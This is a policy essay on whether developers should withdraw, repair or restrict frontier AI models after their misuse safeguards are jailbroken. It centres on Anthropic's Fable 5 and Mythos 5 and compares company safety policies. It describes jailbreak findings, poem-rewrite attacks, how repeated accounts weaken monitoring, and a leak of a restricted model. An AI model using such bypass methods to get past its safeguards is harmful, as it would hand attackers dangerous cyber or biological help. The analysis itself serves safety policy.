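No safeguards stop every jailbreak, so the case for withdrawal requires a standard short of perfection. In 2023, Anthropic proposed one for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. World-class experts would spend at least many dozens of hours attacking the safeguards on each dangerous topic. The safeguards would pass if the experts failed to get help good enough and frequent enough to significantly enable a catastrophe.

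Anthropic promised to fix jailbreaks discovered later "promptly", for example within half the time it would realistically take for catastrophic harm to occur. If an attacker would need 60 days to turn the model's answers into an attack, the developer would have 30 days to fix the jailbreak. A developer that expects to miss such a deadline has a strong reason to withdraw the model until the fix is ready, provided that the jailbreak gives attackers help in causing catastrophic harm. Judging by the public evidence, the Amazon technique did not give such help.

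The deadline could be very short in computer security. Mythos needed only about half an hour to write its Windows exploit. An attacker must still find unpatched machines and break into them, but the whole operation might take only days, while carefully repairing a classifier can take weeks. In biology, the attacker probably needs months in a laboratory, which gives the developer more time, but a repair does not take back instructions that someone has already copied. The deadline should be counted from when the first attacker gets past the safeguards, which the developer may not know.

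The companies' own definitions support the claim that the harm could be very large. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has nearly the same threshold for "severe harm." OpenAI's original policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), stated that a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones could cause millions of deaths.

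Whether the harm is permanent depends more on the domain. Deaths are permanent however they occur, but the owners of a hacked system can often restore it, and defenders have AI models too. Google DeepMind drew a similar distinction when it decided how well to protect its models' weights from theft. It stressed how hard it is to build defenses against biological and similar weapons. For cyberattacks, it counted automated defense and social adaptation as reasons not to require costlier protection of the weights.

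Critics can also object that multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny, unmeasured probability would justify banning almost anything. Suppose that leaving a model with failed safeguards in service for a month adds a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, which many people would consider enough to justify a month without the model. If the added chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is a tenth of a death, and losing a month of the model's medical and security work could easily be worse. These figures are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

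Supporters of withdrawal argue that when the risk is uncertain, a company should choose the action it can reverse. It can restore a model after a month, but it cannot undo deaths caused by misuse. This argument is good for biology but weaker for computer security, because withdrawal also takes the model away from people who are repairing flaws. If an attacker exploits one of those flaws in the meantime, restoring the model will not undo the damage.

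The final step, from the four claims to the conclusion, is probably the weakest. A developer might be able to block the dangerous functions and leave the rest of the model in service. The argument supports ending access to the uplift, but it supports withdrawing the whole model only if no narrower measure would work in time.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all accepted some version of this principle in their original safety policies, published within eight months of one another. The last, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, came out in May 2024. All three policies mainly covered models the companies had not yet released.

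| Original policy | Commitment when required safeguards are missing | Wording on models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause the scaling of models, delay the deployment of new ones, or both | "halt further deployment to new customers" and assess existing uses for serious risks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "we will not continue with deployment of that model" until safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" | No separate clause |
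| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | No separate clause |

Anthropic was the only one of the three to write a procedure for models already deployed. The procedure was mild and applied if the company discovered that a model was more capable than its tests had shown. In an emergency, Anthropic would add the "minimum additional safeguards needed to allow responsible continued service to existing customers." It expected that "de-deployment should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases," because it had designed its capability tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

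That margin gives no protection when the safeguards are weaker than the company believed, as officials alleged Fable 5's were. Anthropic promised the prompt repair described above for such cases. For its more dangerous models, it also promised to keep the ability to restrict access in an extreme emergency that it could not otherwise mitigate.

The phrase "continue with deployment" in OpenAI's rule could cover a model already on the market, but the company's example was a model it had just trained. OpenAI also set up a fast track for urgent changes in its understanding of a model's safety, but didn't specify what should happen to the product. It called pausing deployment or development a "last resort" that might be necessary.

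Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start, because it allowed "additional protocols" instead of a halt. It was looser still by February 2025, when *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* stated that if available safeguards might not be enough, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold." The April 2026 version describes how the company may update its safeguards and risk assessment after release, but does not mention withdrawal as a possible result.

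The clearest promise to withdraw a model comes from Anthropic's May 2025 policy. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, it would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, sending a whole subject to a less capable model or making automated monitoring more sensitive. It would choose the adequate measures that disrupted customers least. If none was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will de-deploy the model." It would then offer a less capable one until the original met the standard, though it thought withdrawal would "rarely be necessary." In February 2026 Anthropic reorganized its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around risk reports and a safety roadmap.

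Under this sequence, the company would withdraw the model only after narrower measures had failed, which answers the objection that withdrawal goes too far. But the company could easily avoid withdrawal, because it decides for itself whether an interim measure gives the same assurance.

Other developers mostly follow the pattern of the original three. METR found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of the twelve policies it compared. Amazon promised not to deploy a model whose safeguards were inadequate, and Meta's instruction for a high-risk model is "Do not release." Neither is worded to cover a model that customers already have. Microsoft said it would "pause development and deployment" if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, which is broad enough to include a model in service.

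The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader than most company policies. Its signatories may proceed with "the making available on the market, and/or the use of the model" only if they find the risks acceptable. People keep using a model after its release, so the most natural reading is that this condition still applies then.

These policies are good evidence that developers found the principle reasonable, at least before applying it became expensive, though not that the principle is correct. But a company that would refuse to release a model with inadequate safeguards needs a reason to keep selling a model whose safeguards are just as inadequate, and few of the policies give one.

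### The release pause and the models already on sale

Anthropic applied the principle to its unreleased models in the fall of 2026. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

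He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches.

The release pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which received most of the press coverage. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Only the release pause concerns consumer safeguards, and it is a case of withholding. Anthropic did not announce that it would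 withdraw any model.

Still, if Anthropic paused because its classifiers are not good enough for its next model, perhaps they are not good enough for the Fable models it already sells. Amodei's reference to what "more capable models require" suggests a reply. A classifier that misses one in 1,000 serious attempts may be acceptable when a successful attacker gains modest help, but not when the attacker gains a complete, working attack.

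Amodei's statement amounts to saying that the present classifiers are too weak for the new model. The critic needs to show that they are also too weak for the current model, which does not follow. The current model requires weaker classifiers than the new one, so the present ones may be strong enough for it. The simple version of the consistency argument therefore fails.

But this shows only that the current models might have adequate safeguards. Whether they do depends partly on what Anthropic discovered. If it learned that the next model was more dangerous than expected, the finding has no bearing on the current ones. But if it learned that its classifiers were easier to evade than it had thought, then *q* is lower for every model that relies on them. Amodei's sentence is compatible with either explanation. And if the next model is only slightly more capable than the one on sale, *q* has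 to fall within a narrow range for Anthropic to be right about both models.

A deployed model may also need stronger safeguards over time, as users build better tools around it and attackers share techniques. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated six months of improvements in how to get the most out of a model as grounds to consider a full reassessment. Fable 5 was almost six months old when Amodei published his essay.

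Some evidence supports Anthropic's side. In August, the company evidently believed it had room to loosen Fable 5's biology classifier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate," but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. Neither point is conclusive, since the first is the company's own judgment and the second is a commentator's general impression.

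Anthropic could also defend treating released and unreleased models differently by arguing that withdrawing a model disrupts customers more than withholding one. That may justify tolerating somewhat more risk from a model on sale, but not much more, because an attack does the same damage whether the model used came out last week or last year. The consistency argument is too weak to show that Anthropic should withdraw its current models, but it gives the company a good reason to publish the standard each model must meet and the test results.

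### Stating the expected deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rule for companies that go ahead without adequate safeguards. He was writing about 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. He thought it plausible that they could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, but they lacked the safeguards their developers' policies required for models with that ability. He put the probability at perhaps 35% for o3, assuming someone had worked to draw out its full abilities. The models outperformed expert virologists on a test of practical virology knowledge, and he knew of no public test that ruled out the danger.

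Greenblatt argued that the companies should have stated their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally with numbers, and hired experts without conflicts of interest to audit their decisions and publish the findings. If a company was not ready to deploy the safeguards but thought that going ahead was justified despite the expected deaths, it should have publicly acknowledged how many deaths it expected and explained its reasoning. In the invented pandemic example above, the company would have to write that it expected ten deaths for each month of service and defend both the figure and the decision.

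This is a demand for disclosure, not withdrawal. Greenblatt thought those models posed much smaller risks than future ones would. Part of his concern was that a company willing to proceed in such circumstances would probably also handle the later, harder risks badly.

Readers who replied to him raised practical objections. One could not imagine a company's lawyers approving such a statement. That is a good explanation for companies' silence, but it does not justify it. Another worried that publicity would encourage people to try to misuse the models and reveal which tasks to attempt. This is a more serious problem, though a company could publish a total without describing the tasks. The same reader suggested reporting the danger to a third party, which would decide whether to make it public.

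Any estimate of expected deaths would be very uncertain, and a company could choose its assumptions to get a reassuring answer. The independent audit is therefore at least as important as the estimate itself. With an audit, outsiders could compare the risk that Anthropic accepts from the Fable models with the risk it refused to accept from the models it held back.

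## The case for keeping the model available while safeguards are repaired

Supporters of repairing a model in service can agree that some models should be withdrawn. In June 2026 Amodei called for rigorous testing of the most capable models. He wrote that releases should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if the models did not meet high standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026). On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company objected. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic was objecting to the standard applied. It held that safeguards can be good enough even when someone has shown a way around them.

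### Defense in depth

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding one that was universal.

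A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak can still affect how much an attacker gains from each one, how hard it is to find and how long it keeps working. Anthropic tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow or very hard to produce, and it used monitoring to detect and stop attacks that succeeded. It called this "defense in depth," a security term for using several imperfect barriers so that an attacker must get past all of them.

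A simple calculation shows why the combination can work. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 10% chance that monitoring closes the account before the next attempt. Without monitoring, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. With monitoring, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts in succession has about a 62% chance of succeeding with at least one. These numbers are invented, and real attackers also learn from their failures, but the example shows that the strategy depends heavily on how easily a banned user can come back, which Anthropic did not discuss in its statement.

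Anthropic concluded that its defenses made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found this ironic, because the company had spent months warning about the dangers of Mythos-class models and now had to argue that models on the market had similar abilities. But the warnings were about the model without safeguards, while the comparison was about what users could get from Fable 5 with them. The two conflict only if the safeguards fail broadly, as officials alleged. The comparison assumes that the safeguards mostly work, so it cannot reassure anyone who thinks they have failed.

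### Whether a recall rule would halt all releases

Anthropic also warned about the precedent, writing that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." That follows if every frontier model has at least one such jailbreak, since none could then stay on the market.

Anthropic's argument defeats a recall rule that ignores severity, but it is less clear that anyone proposed one. Officials claimed that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of a Mythos-class model, and one told Axios that less capable models were not a national security threat. A rule limited to bypasses that serious, in models that capable, would have affected very few models in June 2026, so Anthropic's argument does not defeat a rule that takes severity into account.

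The government had published no severity limit, so other developers could not tell what kind of finding would lead to the next order. Anthropic said on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers had none for deciding which to fix first. A rule that treated every jailbreak alike might also discourage developers from paying outsiders to search for jailbreaks, because any they found could get the developer's own product recalled.

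### Sophisticated users and open models

Anthropic assumes that safeguards are worth repairing. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, is more skeptical. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he considers safeguards only modestly effective, even on hosted models, which users reach through the provider's own systems. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, some of them surprisingly simple. One team got past several models' safeguards by rewriting forbidden requests as poems. Rescorla doubts that jailbreaking will become hard soon, if it ever does.

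Capable attackers can also turn to open-weight models. These models lose little of their ability when their safeguards are removed, and uncensored versions of popular ones are already widely available. Rescorla argues that safeguards on hosted models at best force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the frontier. He therefore wants policy to focus on the consequences of misuse. Governments would help secure hospitals, power and water systems, and widely used open-source software. They would also restrict precursor materials for biological and chemical weapons and try to detect orders for dangerous agents. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) also holds that no way of stopping people from using AI for harmful tasks is foolproof, and that the problem is not unique to Anthropic.

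Rescorla's argument is about safeguards in general, but it extends easily to withdrawal. If serious attackers can switch to another model, withdrawing this one mainly deprives everyone else of it.

This extension is weaker than the original argument. Being slightly behind the frontier may not matter to someone writing fraudulent emails, but Fable 5's lead over the best open-weight models was a large part of the reason for its safeguards. But in June, Moussouris predicted on the Luta Security site that many other models, including open-weight ones, would match Fable and Mythos within months. Even a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix the most important systems. Rescorla's conclusion is about sophisticated, well-funded attackers. It is less convincing for amateurs, who are a major part of the concern in biology and may be unable to set up a powerful model of their own.

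Rescorla's alternative would not be ready soon either. He expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term and notes that many critical systems are underfunded. Safeguards that only delay attackers would give defenders time for the work he recommends. His argument is a strong reason to invest in other defenses, but it does little to justify tolerating a serious failure in a leading model's safeguards.

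One of Rescorla's examples supports keeping the model in service. Engineers used Fable to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in less than two weeks. Rust prevents some common kinds of vulnerability, but rewriting large programs used to be too expensive in most cases. If more secure software is the best defense, withdrawing the model slows that work. He cautions that it is not yet clear how much security such rewrites add, because engineers struggle to review so much new code.

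### What live use reveals

Another argument for keeping the model in service is that public use exposes weaknesses that testing misses. Fable 5 seems to be an example. Testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, yet Amazon told officials about its technique two days after release (though its researchers may have started earlier). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. This goal suggests that outsiders still find flaws that Anthropic's staff miss.

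Real traffic also gives developers information that is hard to get from tests. They can learn about attackers' plans, which testers can only guess at, and see which harmless requests from ordinary users their classifiers block.

But most of this argument supports wider testing rather than general availability. A developer can invite hundreds of outside researchers to attack a model without offering it to everyone. The argument also concerns weaknesses that nobody has found yet, whereas withdrawal usually comes up because someone has found one. Once a developer can reproduce a jailbreak, it learns little more by leaving the model exposed to it. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, so this repair did not require live users.

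Learning from real attacks also requires letting some begin. That may be acceptable when monitoring can interrupt a cyber intrusion early, but it is a poor way to learn about weapons that could start a pandemic.

### Competition and the February 2026 policy revision

If a careful developer withdraws its model and its competitors do not, customers may move to companies with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer would lose revenue and some of its influence over the industry. Anthropic made a similar argument when it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026.

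Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels." This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that standard. But they point out that the commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

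Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it turned some more demanding measures into recommendations that it would not commit to following alone. The new version contains no equivalent of the May 2025 promise to "de-deploy" a model with inadequate safeguards.

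Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In June it applied similar reasoning to a halt in AI development. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause across several countries.

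In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
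- **Politics.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.
- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to build the safeguards that future models would need. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights from theft as "currently not possible."

Supporters add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it might then have had to pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment Anthropic would not follow, and they valued the new public reports on risk.

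Williams and Freund also had serious criticisms. They thought removing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they expected a weaker reaction if Anthropic reported that the risk was too high but justified deployment anyway. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic will also be "grading its own homework," because it mostly judges its own progress. They also noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment, so the policy had no threshold for the kind of misuse that officials feared from Fable 5 four months later. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July.

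The competitive argument applies better to long pauses in development than to short withdrawals. A company that stops training models for a year may never catch up, but one that takes a product offline for three weeks can continue much of its research, though it loses revenue and perhaps customers. A company with a clear lead also has more room to act alone, and by Anthropic's account Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. In version 3.0, Anthropic accepts this point for far more powerful models, saying that if it is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

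Anthropic's release pause in November is also hard to reconcile with the competitive argument. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," but his company had stopped the general release of new frontier models without waiting for competitors to do the same.

Amodei can partly reconcile the two. He distinguishes slowing down from stopping, and a company that pauses releases can still train models. He also believes in a "Race to the Top," in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and recruits, customers and the press push others to adopt it. But both points support a short withdrawal equally well. If Anthropic can hold back its next model until its classifiers improve, it cannot easily claim that competition prevents it from taking the current one offline for a few weeks. It would have to argue instead that a withdrawal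 does too much harm to people who already rely on the model.

### What a stopping rule would need

The main objection to repairing a model while it stays available is that the repairs never have to end. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks. If it responds to each with another classifier, no discovery will ever lead it to take the model offline. To answer this objection, a developer needs to set a rule in advance for when public access will end. The rule would need a severity limit, a deadline and an outside check.

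Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is a reasonable basis for the severity limit. The table uses the public evidence to assess Amazon's technique against the scale's four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that significantly speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Low, since weaker models found the same flaws |
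| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks or targets | Unclear; it found several flaws and produced one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little human effort | Moderate; the rewording was simple, but the researchers then needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known and available online | Probably low at first, but higher after public descriptions appeared |

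A sensible rule would use capability gain and breadth, which measure what an attacker gets, to decide whether a jailbreak is serious enough to end access. It would set the deadline using ease of weaponization and discoverability, which measure how soon an attack could follow. A developer should not simply average the scores, because a harmless trick that everyone knows could then rank as high as a devastating one that few people can find.

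In June Anthropic promised only to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" for the most severe class of jailbreak, and did not mention taking the model offline. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful limit on keeping a model available would apply before any attack, as soon as testers confirmed that a technique gave broad access to the abilities the safeguards were supposed to block.

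Anthropic's 2023 formula, which sets the deadline at half the time an attacker would need, is a good start. But the rule also needs a defined starting point and a consequence for missing the deadline. Starting the clock when someone submits a report that others can reproduce would be better than waiting for the developer to accept that the jailbreak is severe, since the developer could gain time by disputing the finding. Access should end automatically at the deadline unless the repair has passed its tests, because otherwise the developer could keep extending the deadline.

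Someone independent would have to confirm the severity and test the repair. The outside review in version 3.0 is too slow and too rare for this. Anthropic requires it only when a risk report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information, and it gives reviewers 30 days to comment. Its criteria for choosing reviewers are more useful. Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

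Embedded evaluators could act faster because they would already know the company's systems when a report arrived. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, and by late November this work had begun. But he described the evaluators' role as verifying safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping assess alignment, and did not give them the power to take a model offline.

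Under such a stopping rule, the dispute over Fable 5 would have depended mainly on whether Amazon's technique worked on difficult targets. If independent testers had found that it exposed only flaws that weaker models could find, Fable 5 would have stayed in service while Anthropic trained the new classifier. If they had used it to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in a range of well-protected software, Anthropic might have had only days to block the technique before having to take the model offline.

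## The case for restricting access instead of withdrawing the model

A developer can end public access to a model but keep it running for vetted users. Supporters of this middle position would reserve the dangerous functions for those users and give everyone else a narrower product. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the general strategy "differential access," which means shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It lets people who repair security flaws keep using the model, which avoids the main weakness of full withdrawal in computer security.

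Restricting access is enough when a safeguard fails only if the public product doesn't depend on that safeguard. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, carefully vetting Mythos users would achieve little if someone broke Fable 5's cyber classifier. The developer would then have to send every security request to a weaker model, or replace open-ended access with a tool that does only a few things.

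eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes such a tool from Anthropic, which gives users only certain outputs from Mythos 5, such as a vulnerability or a patch. It rejects requests to carry out an attack, and a person must approve each fix before it goes into the code. This is safer than a chatbot without cyber safeguards, but a list of vulnerabilities also helps an attacker who submits someone else's code. Anyone can get open-source code, so a narrow tool still leaves some need to know who is using it.

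### How vetting works

Google has published fairly specific rules for access to its strongest security models, though each of the main rules leaves a gap. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme through which the company gives these models to outside organizations. Google first admits governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology platforms whose software millions of people rely on, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Partners may do work that could also serve an attacker, such as analyzing malware or simulating an authorized attack, if the purpose is defense or academic research.

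| Fairwind rule | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background check on the organization's security history and ethical record | A front company applies | A reputable organization has a dishonest employee |
| Access only for internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams | Too many people hold accounts | A large company may still have hundreds of eligible staff |
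| Individual logins that resist phishing | An outsider steals a password | A user lets someone else work in an open session |
| Tracking of employees' access and use | An insider misuses the model | The partner does the tracking and may miss the misuse |
| No sharing, redistribution or sale | Resale of access | A contract deters only people who expect to be caught |

Anthropic lifts different safeguards for different professions. In June 2026 it gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. It planned to give a small number of biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Someone who stole a biologist's account would therefore get little help with hacking. The 30-day data retention rule also covers Mythos 5, so Anthropic can still examine what vetted users have done.

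Anthropic also has levels of access between the public product and Mythos. It said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that its Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityWeek reported that the company would next allow more dual-use work on those models, including confirming that reported flaws are real and deciding which to fix first, and would then offer Mythos-class access. Liu, an applicant, wrote in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that vetted individuals as well as organizations could qualify when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists as the users of the current version, with a separate verification program for the scientists.

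### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has produced the most evidence about what restricted access can achieve. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 because it feared that Mythos Preview would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first participants. Roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model.

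In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic itself found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Soon after the update, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements.

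Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97, about 6%, had a confirmed patch. The figure probably understates the program's benefit, because some reports must have been recent and companies also repair their own products. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found.

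Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but that helps only if they use it to install patches. About 1,500 reported flaws still had no confirmed patch after six weeks, which weakens the case for restriction somewhat. Giving the model to more organizations may add to this backlog. Funding maintainers could do more good, and Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work on patching.

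The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he called the program "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it odd that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it could let an independent auditor inspect a sample. If Schneier is right about the other models, restricting Mythos deprived both attackers and excluded defenders of less than Anthropic supposed.

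### The programs that followed

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5 to the public, and it meant this split as a first step. It planned to add partners steadily, in consultation with the US government, and then let security organizations apply through a more systematic program. The export control order interrupted this plan after three days. When officials relented on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and institutions became eligible to use Mythos 5 again (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

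Those few days, when only vetted organizations had the model, are the best example of restriction as an alternative to complete withdrawal. The other programs described here mostly began with a model that the public had never used, so they show that a developer can admit users gradually, but not that it can restrict a widely used model to a short list of users in an emergency. Anthropic already had a list of partners in June, yet two weeks passed before it and the government could restore access to any of them. A developer that wants to use restriction as an emergency measure should agree on the list with the relevant officials beforehand.

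OpenAI has argued for giving more people access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Lawfare contrasts this approach, which OpenAI calls "controlled acceleration," with Anthropic's small cohort. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wrote of "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted people across society. The program's participants include US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave the model to government testers in the United States and Britain to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

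OpenAI wrote that it cannot rely on "vetted access alone", or on any other single kind of safeguard, because cybersecurity touches almost every field. It has also become more cautious with stronger models, placing limits on GPT-5.6 and on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features. For biology, OpenAI announced a special access program alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, which offered a less restricted version to vetted customers in areas such as biodefense and the life sciences.

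Google's restriction was the shortest. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach" (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Outside Google, only the Fairwind Program's more than 650 members, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could use the model.

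These members got a version without cyber guardrails. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google was meanwhile strengthening its safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

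Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The thirteen-day restriction may have been long enough to adjust a classifier, but it left very little time to repair hospital software. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that Google was using early users' feedback to refine the safeguards. Defenders working without cyber guardrails can reveal much more about what the model can do than about how well those guardrails work. The short restriction looks more like a last round of testing than a serious head start for defenders, although Fairwind members had been using a smaller security model since early September.

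### Leaks and false identities

Unauthorized users have already gained access to at least one restricted model. A handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member had some access through a job with an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed the model's location, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

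The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach, about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That is reassuring about the company's network but less relevant to misuse, because an attacker who can send requests to the model doesn't need to break into anything else.

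A developer can fix part of this failure by checking every request against a list of approved users, so that finding the model's address is not enough. But David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable anyway, because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A rough calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose 3,000 people have accounts and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of sharing or losing control of one. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then about 95%. With 300 people it is about 26%. The calculation treats these risks as independent, which they are not really within one company, but the number of users clearly matters.

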